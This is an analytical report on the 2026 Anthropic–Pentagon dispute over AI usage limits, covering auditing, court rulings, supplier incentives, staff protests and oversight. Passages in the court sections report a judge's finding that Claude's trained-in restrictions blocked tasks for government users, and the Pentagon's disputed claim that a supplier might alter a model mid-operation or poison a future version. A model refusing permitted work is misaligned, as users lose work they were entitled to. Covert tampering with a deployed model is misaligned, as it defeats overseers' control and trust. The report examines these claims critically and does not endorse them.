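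For a company to learn whether a military unit has broken the contract's terms, the contract would have to appoint an auditor. This could be a firm or research institute with security clearances that both sides trusted. It could read the full terms, inspect the logs on the classified network, and tell the company only which clause a unit had broken and whether the problem had been fixed. The contract would have to establish in advance that the company may receive these findings, since even a one-line finding might be classified.

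The auditor would need to know that nobody had edited the log. OpenAI's July principles mention audit logs as an extra safeguard where the risk warrants it, and a standard technique can make such a log tamper-evident. It uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the text changes. Each new fingerprint covers the latest entry together with the previous fingerprint:

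fingerprintₙ = H(fingerprintₙ₋₁, entryₙ)

Altering an old entry therefore changes every fingerprint after it. If the system sends the auditor its latest fingerprint each day, the auditor can later recalculate the chain and check whether it still matches the fingerprints received. The fingerprint does not reveal the prompts, so security officials might let it leave the classified network even though the log has to stay.

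The method cannot reveal prompts that the system never logged, or work that a unit did with another supplier's model. It also does not identify which entries matter. In the illustration, a random sample of 3,000 prompts has only about a 3% chance of including any of the 300 forbidden ones, so the auditor would have to choose where to look, starting with offices that have many high risk scores or that hold purchased data on Americans. To check the weapons limit, the auditor would also have to compare the model's target lists with the record of who approved each strike.

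The Pentagon could reasonably object that every extra person with access to its operations is another possible leak. Even the number of prompts could be sensitive, because a sudden rise might reveal that an attack is being prepared. Auditing on the military's premises some months later would reduce both risks. The delay matters less for surveillance, because a programme may run for years and a quarterly audit could end it early. An audit after an unlawful or forbidden strike can only help prevent the next one.

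In an October letter to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, OpenAI said it supported requiring annual independent audits and "effective shutdown controls", according to Broadband Breakfast. The letter does not commit the company to an audit of its Pentagon work, and none of the published contract terms provides for one. The government would also have to clear the auditor and could later withdraw the clearance, so an audit would continue only as long as the Pentagon allowed it.

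## What happens when a company holds to its terms

If a company learns from an auditor, a classifier or an embedded engineer that a military unit has crossed a red line, it has few options for responding.

### Four remedies and what they cost

- It can complain to the Pentagon or to the prime contractor. This costs little and may be enough if the breach was a mistake, but officials may take even a question as a sign of disloyalty.
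- It can end the contract, if the terms allow that. The company loses the revenue and may stop nothing, because a model like Claude Gov keeps working without its maker. A supplier that runs its model in its own cloud could stop more, but only by cutting off troops who rely on it.
- It can withhold the next version. The military keeps the old model, which falls behind rival models within months. This pressure works slowly and gives the Pentagon time to find another supplier.
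- It can sue. A case takes months or years and usually ends in money at best. The company might also need classified records to prove the breach.

No AI company is publicly known to have used any of these remedies after catching the military in a breach. Anthropic's dispute was a simpler test of whether a company could keep its written terms after the Pentagon told it to drop them.

### From the first demand to the designation

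The talks began in autumn 2025 with a plan to put Claude on GenAI.mil. Pentagon officials told Anthropic that it must first remove all its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of them, and from 4 December Amodei and Michael exchanged emails and draft clauses about the two that remained. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that these private negotiations stayed respectful.

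The argument became public in January. Amodei published a long essay calling for "bright red lines" against abuses of AI by democracies, and newspapers, citing unnamed sources, reported both sides' positions. Amodei and Michael each complained to the other about the coverage.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He did not suggest that the models were unsafe or insecure. He then gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the all-lawful-uses term. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and bar it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions.

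The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president require companies to put government orders first. Hegseth's threat to use it implied that the military needed Claude, which was hard to reconcile with his other threat, which implied that Claude was too dangerous to use. But the threat to use the act was serious, because Anthropic's two limits existed only in writing. The Pentagon could have demanded the same model without them, and Anthropic could have supplied it without retraining. It is less clear that the law could force a company to train a refusal out of a model. Hegseth never used the act, so no court has ruled on either question.

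On 26 February, Amodei publicly wrote that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" give the Pentagon the access it wanted. He also wrote that the company had never objected to any particular military operation.

President Trump issued his order to federal agencies at 3:47 p.m. the next day, 73 minutes before Hegseth's deadline. He wrote that the company would face "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help during the six-month phase-out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and went further, forbidding any company that did business with the military to do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, that would have covered Amazon, which sells cloud services to both.

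Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March, while Michael was still negotiating.

### The Pentagon's reasons

Michael, who had led the negotiations, also wrote the risk assessment, a four-page memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that a "potentially manageable" business negotiation had become an unacceptable threat. He said Anthropic had insisted on terms stricter than the law, asked for an approval role in operations, turned hostile in the press, and questioned the use of its technology during active operations.

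Michael's most alarming technical claim was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations" if it thought the military had crossed a red line. A commander could hardly accept a tool with that weakness, so the claim would have justified drastic action if it had been true.

On 17 March, Michael told the court in a declaration that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. The government did not defend this claim for long. A week later, his second declaration dealt only with model updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers had written that real-time access was not the Pentagon's "true concern" and had argued instead that Anthropic might secretly poison a future version.

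That fear applies to every supplier's models. The Pentagon also checked its existing Anthropic software for malicious changes, and the government never told the court it had found any.

### What the executive asked

Michael's remaining evidence was a conversation he described in his declaration of 17 March. He said that an Anthropic executive, whom he did not name, had talked to a company that supplies the military with operational software and had "question[ed] the propriety" of Claude's use in an operation. Press reports link the conversation to the January raid in Venezuela.

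The executive's exact words are not public, and Lin could not tell from the record whether the executive had asked if Claude worked properly, asked if the use was allowed, or objected to the raid on moral grounds. Either question would have been routine, the first as customer support and the second as compliance work, but a moral objection would have come closer to what Michael feared.

Michael himself wrote that the existing terms "clearly permitted" the use. If he was right, Anthropic had no contractual grounds to object, and it did not claim any.

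Lin treated the episode as a single question with no consequences, while the appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, described it as a dispute over whether Anthropic's terms barred Claude from an ongoing operation. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in the majority opinion, archived by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, that the dispute left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude "would perform as needed and intended".

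Lin's account fits the known facts better, since Amodei had already told the Pentagon that he did not object. But Katsas's worry is understandable, because an officer who hears during a war that the supplier is asking about an operation may wonder what the supplier will do next.

### Two statutes

Hegseth relied on two laws that use similar names for the danger but define it differently. Anthropic had to challenge them in separate courts (Anthropic, 2026).

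| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A defence law drafted in 2010 | The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who might cause the harm | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add functions or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add functions, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| Where a company can challenge it | An ordinary federal trial court | The D.C. Circuit only |
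| Result for Anthropic | Won, 27 August | Lost 2 to 1, 25 September |

Both laws require a written finding that exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

### The California ruling

Lin ruled on the section 3252 designation, and also on Trump's order to all agencies and Hegseth's ban on doing business with Anthropic. The government conceded that no statute authorised the ban.

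Her central finding was that officials had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, which the First Amendment forbids. She relied on Hegseth's condemnation of the company's "arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and on a memorandum in which Michael cited its statements to the press as a reason for distrust. The punishment also came one day after Amodei's public refusal, although Anthropic's limits had been in place for about two years and the Pentagon had never before recorded a supply chain concern about the company.

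The government replied that it would have acted the same way if Anthropic had refused quietly. Lin rejected this, partly because Michael kept negotiating a new contract with the company after the designation, which made little sense if officials feared it would commit sabotage.

She also found that the designation failed on its own terms:

- An adversary who might sabotage a system works in secret, while Anthropic had stated its limits openly.
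- The Pentagon gave Anthropic no notice or chance to reply beforehand, and showed no emergency that would excuse this.
- Nothing in the record discussed any less intrusive measure.
- Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote this one himself.

Her finding that Anthropic has no access to deployed models removed the Pentagon's original reason for the designation.

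Anthropic lost one claim, that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin barred the government from punishing Anthropic in these ways, but the Pentagon could still lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic and buy from another supplier. Her ruling did not require the military to respect either red line.

Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. On 3 September, government lawyers argued in Washington that Lin's decision did not affect the other designation, according to MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026).

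### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The D.C. Circuit had shown its reluctance to interfere in wartime early in the case. On 8 April it refused to suspend the section 4713 designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war.

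In September, Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for excluding Claude. He pointed out that Anthropic trains restrictions into its models, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users. Lin described only one such incident, the CDC's trouble with the commercial model.

The restrictions are already in the model when the military receives it. Katsas's reasoning therefore does not depend on Anthropic being able to reach a deployed model, and Lin's finding on access does not refute it. The military also needs new versions to keep up with its enemies. Anthropic trains every new version of Claude, so even if the Pentagon fully trusted its current copy, it would need to trust the company again at each update.

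The majority also held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant, since what counted was "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case, explains the majority's reasoning. Anthropic had argued that section 4713 targets hostile states and other bad actors. The majority answered that "manipulate" can mean to operate or control skilfully, and "deny" can mean to decline to allow.

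Katsas also rejected the constitutional claims. In his view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing an essential contract term, not for supporting AI regulation. He found that the company received prompt notice and a fair chance to object afterwards. Anthropic received Hegseth's letter on 4 March but did not get the underlying determination until 19 March, ten days after it sued.

The two rulings conflict less than the headlines suggested, because Lin was also judging a government-wide ban and a boycott that the government barely defended. They do disagree about the Pentagon's motive. Under the D.C. ruling, a supplier may criticise military policy, but if it openly insists on a limit the Pentagon considers unacceptable, the Pentagon can exclude it from the whole supply chain, even if the supplier is honest and loyal.

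### Henderson's dissent and the request for a rehearing

At the hearing in May, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson said she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

The dissenting judge used the same rules of interpretation as the majority, together with the law's history, and reached the opposite result. She concluded that Congress was worried about "nefarious actors" who commit "intentionally subversive acts" by deception. She warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon finds unreasonable poses "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation.

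Henderson has the better reading of the list. Sabotage, malicious functions and data extraction are all hostile acts, so "otherwise manipulate" most naturally means other acts of that kind. Her warning about the consequences is also sound, because software companies restrict the use of their products all the time. The majority's best argument is that Congress wrote "any person" in 2018, when the older law already had the narrower "an adversary". But the broader wording expands who might do harm, which does not show that stating a contract term is a kind of harm.

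The Pentagon has one good practical point. It often gets Claude inside another company's product, so Claude might remain in its systems even if it didn't buy from Anthropic. Lin noted that Michael never raised this problem in the memorandum, and that ordinary procurement rules already appear to deal with risky subcontractors.

On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, either by the same three judges or by the full court. It argued that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without requiring evidence of hostility or bad motive. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic also argued that Hegseth had skipped the notice Congress required, and that the decision conflicts with Lin's.

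Leon Panetta, a former defence secretary and CIA director, supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing by the full court, as did other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians (Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, objected that the majority had relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words supported a different reading.

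Morse expects the full court to take the case, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small basis for a forecast, and the court had not announced a decision when he wrote on 20 November.

Until it does, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and out of the work contractors do for it. Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's other business, including sales to civilian agencies and to defence contractors for work unrelated to the military.

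### How fast the Pentagon replaced Claude

The Pentagon's chief information officer ordered all its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Lin dates the order to 5 March, while Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) uses the appeals court's date of 6 March. The deadline was therefore 1 or 2 September.

The Pentagon narrowly missed it. On 10 September, Michael estimated that about 90% of classified work had moved. He had pushed for the change, and he did not explain how he arrived at the figure.

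Replacements were available almost immediately, because xAI and OpenAI had both reached deals for classified systems by the end of the day Trump gave his order.

Six months is quick for a large organisation to replace software in sensitive systems, but it is a long time in a war. The bombing of Iran began the day after Trump's order, when most of the replacement work had yet to be done. The military needed Claude more in those first weeks than it would later. Anthropic did not try to exploit this. It had offered to help with the transition, it could not switch off the deployed copies, and Trump had threatened prosecution if it was unhelpful.

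Anthropic estimated that the full set of penalties would cut its revenue from defence contractors and related customers by 50% to 100%, and its total 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. By comparison, the Pentagon agreement itself was worth at most $200 million over two years. More than 100 business customers contacted the company, worried about the designation, and one partner replaced Claude in its work for the Food and Drug Administration. Lin's temporary injunction of 26 March prevented much of the damage. Without a similar injunction, a company that relied more on defence work might have gone out of business before winning its case.

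### Why one refusal has little force

Suppose suppliers A and B offer equally good models, and the military's business is worth $100 million a year in profit. Each supplier can hold to a limit or accept any lawful use. If both make the same choice, they split the business. If only one accepts any lawful use, it gets all of it.

| | B holds | B accepts |
|---|---|---|
| A holds | A $50m, B $50m; neither model is available for the restricted use | A $0, B $100m; B's model is available |
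| A accepts | A $100m, B $0; A's model is available | A $50m, B $50m; both models are available |

Whatever B does, A earns $50 million more by accepting. If A holds alone, it loses the business and the military gets the restricted use anyway. A might still hold if the limit is worth more than $50 million to it in other ways, such as by keeping valued staff or attracting other customers. A penalty like the designation raises the amount the limit must be worth, since A then loses business well beyond the military contract.

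Two suppliers that both hold to their terms earn exactly as much as two that both accept the customer's, so the limit would cost them nothing if each could rely on the other to hold firm. But they may not be able to agree to this, because competition law restricts agreements between rivals on the terms they will offer a customer.

The customer's side of the example shows when a lone refusal can work. The military will switch to the supplier that accepts if

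value of the restricted use > quality lost by switching + cost of switching

Suppose the restricted use is worth $10 million to the military, the stricter supplier's model is worth $4 million more than its rival's, and switching costs $3 million. The military switches, because it gains $10 million and gives up $7 million. If the stricter supplier's lead grows to $8 million, switching would mean giving up $11 million, so the military stays.

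If Hegseth objected to suppliers setting any limits at all, as his talk of a veto suggests, that objection adds to the left-hand side. The Pentagon could then have good reason to switch suppliers even if it had no plans for mass surveillance.

A company that refuses alone has some protection while its product is hard to replace, but that protection shrinks as the Pentagon adopts the modular software that Hegseth ordered. The refusal would be stronger if rivals each decided independently to keep the same limit, because the Pentagon could not then avoid the limit by switching suppliers. A law that bound every supplier would have the same effect, and no company would be penalized for going first.

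A large lead in quality would also help, and Anthropic soon had one in cybersecurity. In April it announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding software flaws, and gave government partners access. The White House discussed working with Anthropic on it. According to news reports cited by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, began to deploy Mythos weeks after the Pentagon had declared Anthropic's products a security risk. But there is no sign that Anthropic used this interest to win back its two limits.

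### Did the refusal change anything?

One reading of these events is that Anthropic kept its terms and lost the customer without depriving the military of anything it wanted. Most of the evidence about actual use supports this. The military had other models within months, and Michael said that Maven's users preferred them. Nobody has identified any surveillance or weapon that the refusal prevented, although any such case would probably be secret.

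The designation may also have made other companies less willing to refuse terms. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment, and the D.C. ruling gives them more reason to fear it. Any of the eight companies that disliked a term in its May agreement had just seen another company designated after objecting publicly.

The other reading is that Anthropic lost the contract but set a public standard its rivals then had to address. The timing gives this some support. OpenAI published its red lines two days after Amodei's refusal and got stronger wording on surveillance days later. Google's reported April contract also mentions both issues Anthropic raised, though in weaker terms.

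OpenAI's March wording is the best evidence for this view. Within days of excluding one company over its surveillance limit, the Pentagon accepted a clause from OpenAI that, on the more plausible reading, forbids some of the same conduct. Without the public dispute, far fewer people would have read OpenAI's contract closely enough to object.

But OpenAI might have asked for some limits anyway, and its weapons clause adds little to existing rules. The Pentagon seems to have been willing to sign statements about surveillance and weapons as long as they were tied to the law. Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even if the law allowed the use, and no rival is known to have obtained such a limit on weapons.

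The refusal therefore seems to have changed the surveillance terms in some contracts, but there is no evidence yet that it changed what the military does. xAI's contract could help test this effect on contracts, because xAI reached its deal for classified systems by 23 February, three days before Amodei's refusal, while OpenAI and Google reached theirs afterwards. If xAI's original terms contain nothing on surveillance or autonomous weapons, Anthropic's refusal probably influenced the later contracts. If they contain clauses similar to the later ones, the Pentagon was already offering that wording before Anthropic refused.

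## Staff pressure for stricter limits

If a company expects to lose its best engineers over the Pentagon's terms, it has to weigh that loss against the value of the contract. Google employees first tested this leverage over Project Maven, long before the military used language models.

### Google and Project Maven, 2018

In March 2018 the news site Gizmodo revealed that Google was helping the Pentagon analyse drone footage (Gray, 2018, *Google Employees Resigning Over Controversial Pentagon Contract*). Employees then wrote an open letter demanding that Google cancel its work on the drone project, Maven, and "draft, publicize and enforce a clear policy" that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Over 4,000 employees signed the letter, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software*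 (2018). By mid-May more than a dozen employees had resigned, according to a Gizmodo report cited by Peter Asaro, an academic who supported the protest.

Google's management defended the contract at first. Diane Greene, who ran its cloud business, tried to reassure staff at a companywide meeting, and the company called its Maven work "non-offensive". Google then gave way, declining to renew the contract and publishing principles that ruled out AI for weapons meant mainly to injure people and for surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Those principles also led Google to drop its bid for a separate $10 billion contract that year, according to Turner (2026) in *Why I left Google DeepMind*.

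The Google staff protest won more from a company than any AI protest since, but it didn't stop the military work, which Palantir took over. Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons on 4 February 2025, in a post co-written by Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory.

Google also made another revolt harder to organise. Laura Nolan, an engineer who resigned over Maven, told Fortune that the company shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network. The article, *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026), is by a reporter with the same surname.

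### The letters of 2026

Employees wrote three main letters while the Pentagon was negotiating with their companies:

| Letter | Demand | Signatures |
|---|---|---|
| "We Will Not Be Divided", 26 February, to the leaders of Google and OpenAI | Keep refusing use of their models for domestic mass surveillance and for killing without human oversight | Nearly 900 by 10 March |
| To Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, late February | No surveillance of Americans with Gemini, and no autonomous weapons without human oversight | About 250 |
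| To Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, April | Refuse all classified work | About 600 when Google signed its deal, and perhaps 1,000 by early May |

The number of signatures on the February letter grew quickly. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind and OpenAI employees demand Anthropic-style red lines on Pentagon surveillance* counted nearly 50 signatories from OpenAI and 175 from Google. Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* later counted more than 450, almost 400 of them from Google. Fortune (2026) reported nearly 900. For the letter to Dean, The Decoder cites a New York Times count of more than 100, while Turner, who organised it, says about 250 people signed within a day or two.

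Employees who signed "We Will Not Be Divided" were trying to solve a problem between competing suppliers, each of which gains by accepting whatever the other refuses. They wrote that the Pentagon was "trying to divide each company with fear that the other will give in" (quoted in O'Brien, 2026, *Former General sees Pentagon painting 'bullseye' on Anthropic*). Employees of rival companies can campaign together for the same limit more easily than the companies can agree on one. But their signatures were not binding, and xAI had already reached its classified deal, so the Pentagon would have had a supplier even if both Google and OpenAI had refused.

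The April letter went much further. Its signatories called rejecting classified work "the only way to guarantee" that Google would not become associated with inhumane uses, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. Their claim follows from the monitoring problem, since a company that cannot see how the military uses its model cannot promise its staff that the use is acceptable. Turner thought a ban on all classified work was the wrong limit, but he signed because he preferred it to having no limit.

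Google signed its classified deal anyway. Management told staff in a memo that the company "proudly" works with the US military, but never announced the contract internally. A DeepMind researcher told Fortune that many colleagues had not heard of the deal.

The April letter also had much less support than the one in 2018. Alphabet, Google's parent company, employed about 85,000 people in spring 2018 and about 190,000 by late 2025. Nearly 5% of the workforce signed the Maven letter, compared with about 0.5% for the April letter, even using the higher count of signatures. The percentages somewhat understate the April letter's significance, because many of its signatories were AI researchers, whom Google would find hardest to replace.

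### Staff who accept military work

The letters show how many employees objected, but nobody has published a poll of everyone else at these companies. Many critics accept some military work. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics operations teams at OpenAI, wrote that AI "has an important role in national security" when she resigned in March. The contract language Turner drafted for Google allowed missile defence. At OpenAI, Boaz Barak argued publicly that a safety stack could catch mass surveillance, so the company did not have to refuse the contract.

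At Anthropic, most visible staff opinion supported management. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon's showdown with Anthropic* reported that employees backed Amodei's red lines and that his stance could help the company recruit idealistic engineers. The red lines these employees defended were two exceptions within a large military business.

A narrow demand may also win allies outside the company. Jack Shanahan, the retired Air Force general who led Maven during the employee revolt at Google, called Anthropic's red lines "reasonable" and said he sympathized with the company more than he had with Google in 2018. He thought language models were not ready for national security work, least of all fully autonomous weapons.

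Employees who object to company vetoes can apply the Pentagon's argument about accountability even more strongly to staff protests. Voters did not choose Amodei or the 600 Google engineers, and the engineers may not even represent their own colleagues. The protesters can answer that they are only deciding what to do with their own labour. That is a good answer when someone resigns or refuses to work on a project, but it is weaker when they demand that the whole company refuse, because colleagues who want to do the work would lose the chance.

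### Resignations and a union

Kalinowski announced her resignation on 7 March. She wrote that surveillance without judicial oversight and lethal autonomy without human authorisation "deserved more deliberation than they got". She also objected that OpenAI had announced the deal "without the guardrails defined", according to The Nightly's *OpenAI hardware chief Caitlin Kalinowski resigns over Pentagon AI deal*. Early headlines exaggerated her role, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's hardware and robotics chief quits over military deal* (2026) later added a correction that she had not led robotics engineering.

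Turner left Google DeepMind after the April deal. When he published his account in July, he knew of only one other person who had left over it, René Mayrhofer, a director of Android platform security. Another DeepMind engineer, Sofia Liguori, used sick leave and holiday to stop work the day after the announcement, and resigned in October. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she objected to Google's contracts with both the US and Israeli militaries. *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (Slashdot, 2026) says the BBC spoke to several other DeepMind workers who had resigned or were about to.

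Dean's departure from Google in August is the most senior and the hardest to interpret. He had signed a 2018 pledge not to support lethal autonomous weapons, and Turner criticised him in July for staying after the deal, but no public evidence connects his departure to the Pentagon. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026), a report on the same shake-up, points to the laboratory's other troubles.

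Some staff in DeepMind's London office chose to stay and organise. On 5 May they asked Google to recognise two unions, the Communication Workers Union and Unite. They wanted Google to restore its ban on AI for weapons and mass surveillance, set up independent ethics oversight, and let staff refuse projects on moral grounds, according to Particle.news' *Google DeepMind Staff in London Launch Union Drive Over Military AI Deals*.

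Google declined to recognise the unions on 20 May but offered talks through a state-backed conciliation service. If talks failed, the unions could ask Britain's Central Arbitration Committee to order recognition (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). Steinhorn reported on 1 December in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (2026) that about 1,200 staff would soon vote.

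A win would give the union less than its members want, because recognition ordered by the committee covers bargaining only over pay, hours and holiday, and Google could still refuse to discuss Pentagon contracts. The union might influence those contracts in other ways, for example by dropping a pay demand in return for an ethics clause or by calling a strike in a lawful dispute over pay.

### Why a few people may matter more than a thousand

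Staff pressure relies on scarce skills, publicity and inside knowledge. Turner's campaign relied mainly on scarce skills. He reasoned that Google would hardly notice if 100 ordinary research engineers left, but would fear losing ten, or perhaps even one, of its stars. He chose Dean, who jointly led the Gemini project and had already signed the pledge.

Turner deliberately avoided a plan that needed several senior people to threaten resignation together. Management could offer each a retention bonus, and none could be sure that the others would refuse it. If a few accepted, the rest would probably give up. One person acting alone avoids that problem, but the plan's success then depends entirely on that person.

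Turner also prepared a 25-page proposal so that Dean would have something specific to ask for. It combined contract limits with a seven-member review body chosen by the chief scientist. Two seats would go to the cloud business, and the body could delay a deal for up to ten days. Management could overrule the review body, but a yearly report to all AI staff would disclose any such decision.

Dean met Turner for lunch in March but did not take up the suggestion to lead this body. Hassabis sent Turner to two senior policy staff, who had not given him an assessment by the time Google signed. Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected the terms anyway. He argues that Google could then have refused to sign, which might have encouraged other companies to do the same.

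### Where the pressure fails

Employees cannot object to a use they don't know about. Engineers in 2018 could judge Maven because they knew it analysed drone video. Employees have no such specific use to judge when the military runs a general model on a classified network. Liguori, an Italian living in London, would have had little chance of learning from the inside how the military used the model, since US security clearances normally go only to American citizens.

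General models also make it harder for staff to refuse military work. An engineer could keep their work out of the Maven project by declining to join it, but someone who improves Gemini's reasoning improves it for all its users, from schools to targeting staffs. The union's proposed right to refuse projects would therefore protect people assigned to a military product but do little for most of those whose work ends up in one.

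Threatening to resign is most effective before the company signs a deal with the military. Resigning afterwards can still bring publicity, but it also removes a critic from the company and leaves a workforce more willing to accept the next deal. Once the military has its copy of the model, even a mass walkout would not interrupt an operation.

Giving in to staff has also become riskier for companies since 2018. Google lost a contract and some goodwill when it left Maven, but giving in during 2026 could have brought it a designation like Anthropic's. Its managers also had more bargaining power over their employees by then. Laura Nolan said layoffs had weakened tech workers and companies now hope AI can replace some engineers.

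### Whistleblower protection for classified work

An employee with a clearance may see a misuse that colleagues can only guess at. The main protection is section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code. It forbids defence contractors to punish employees who report lawbreaking related to a contract, gross mismanagement, or a substantial danger to public safety. The employee may go to Congress, an inspector general, the Pentagon officials who manage the contract, or a company manager responsible for dealing with misconduct. Apart from its uncertain cover for reports of lawful uses, the law has other gaps:

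- It excludes work for intelligence agencies. Section 3234 of title 50 protects those contractors' employees if they use approved channels, but it leaves enforcement to the president, who also commands the agencies they may be reporting.
- It refers to contracts and grants, so it may not cover "other transaction" agreements such as the July 2025 prototype deals.
- It does not protect leaks of classified information to journalists, which prosecutors can charge under the Espionage Act.

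An employee also needs a clearance to keep doing the job. Federal law forbids agencies from revoking a clearance in retaliation, but courts are reluctant to second-guess clearance decisions.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on advanced AI, protects some safety staff who report catastrophic risks. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity, so the law offers little protection to staff who report a military use that the Pentagon's lawyers have approved.

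Speaking up can be risky for employees. Three former OpenAI employees say the company fired them for being outspoken about safety, while OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information (Huo, 2026, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*). That dispute did not involve classified or military work, but on a classified project, an employee accused of mishandling information could face prosecution as well as dismissal.

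### What the pressure changed in 2026

At Google, staff pressure seems to have made the Pentagon hesitate without improving the contract. On 9 March, Dean and other employees of Google and OpenAI signed a legal brief supporting Anthropic. The New York Times later reported that the brief and memories of Maven made some officials wary of relying on Google, because the company might "bow out again". Turner counts this as a partial success. But it may also have led to looser limits, since a supplier known for backing out has more reason to accept the customer's wording.

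The deal Google signed in April still had weaker limits than OpenAI's. But Google stopped bidding for a separate drone contract, which Turner attributes to an internal ethics review. Such a review can work when the contract names the weapon, but reviewers have much less to examine when the contract allows any lawful use.

OpenAI's 2 March additions to its Pentagon contract, which tightened the surveillance terms, are the best candidate for a case where staff pressure worked. The deal had provoked dissent among employees and a customer boycott of ChatGPT, and Altman apologised for how "sloppy and opportunistic" it had looked. OpenAI's account mentions neither staff nor critics, and describes the additions as a joint effort with the Pentagon to make shared principles clear. But it seems very unlikely that OpenAI would have reopened a contract it had just signed if nobody had complained.

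The effect of staff pressure is much harder to separate from that of public pressure, because both groups were protesting in the same few days. Kalinowski's resignation cannot have caused the additions, because she left five days after OpenAI published them. The February letter could have contributed, but its signatories asked for limits on weapons as well as surveillance, and the additions covered only surveillance.

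The comparison with Google suggests that public criticism mattered more than staff pressure. Far more Google employees than OpenAI employees signed the February letter, yet Google accepted weaker terms two months later, and its deal attracted less public attention. But OpenAI also had unusual bargaining power at the start of March, because the Pentagon had just ordered the removal of its main classified model and needed a replacement.

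The evidence suggests that protest of some kind probably got the contract reopened, and that the new wording could only be as strict as the Pentagon would accept. How much the staff contributed may only become clear if OpenAI's messages from those days become public, as Anthropic's emails did when it sued.

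## Rules and oversight from outside the contract

Congress can forbid a military use of AI even if the Pentagon disagrees, and government lawyers, testers and inspectors can read records that suppliers aren't allowed to see. These powers go well beyond any company's, but they work only if officials are willing and able to use them during a war.

### Checks inside the Pentagon

Military lawyers advise commanders on strikes, so they work closest to the decisions. In February 2025 Hegseth dismissed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, saying he did not want lawyers who acted as roadblocks. The lawyers on targeting staffs kept their jobs, but the dismissals may make them more reluctant to object to a strike that a commander wants.

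In 1983 Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to test weapons independently of the officials who buy them. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff by about half. Liang (2026) reports in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* that the Pentagon's latest budget request would also cut the office's funding by two-thirds. With fewer testers of its own, the Pentagon has to rely more on what suppliers tell it, including the risk forecasts that the July 2025 agreements require. Khlaaf told The Intercept that a company reporting on the risks of its own product has a conflict of interest, and that independent assessments would serve the public better.

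The Pentagon also has staff who work on preventing and investigating harm to civilians, under an instruction it issued in December 2023. The Intercept has reported that the Pentagon under Hegseth sharply cut this staff and brought in AI assessments. If a program assesses civilian harm using the same database that was used to select the target, it may repeat errors such as the wrong label in Minab.

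The Pentagon's inspector general can investigate almost anything in the department and reports to both Congress and the defence secretary. Trump dismissed the inspector general in January 2025, along with more than a dozen from other agencies. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone. Even a confident inspector general has limited power in wartime, because the defence secretary may block an investigation that involves operational plans or intelligence, though he must give Congress his reasons.

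### Senator Warren's letters

Warren, who sits on the Senate Armed Services Committee, wrote to Hegseth about military AI on 23 March and again on 6 July. She repeated her warning that a standard allowing all lawful uses "leaves the door wide open" to violations of civil liberties and harm to civilians. In her second letter, she asked ten questions and set a deadline of 20 July.

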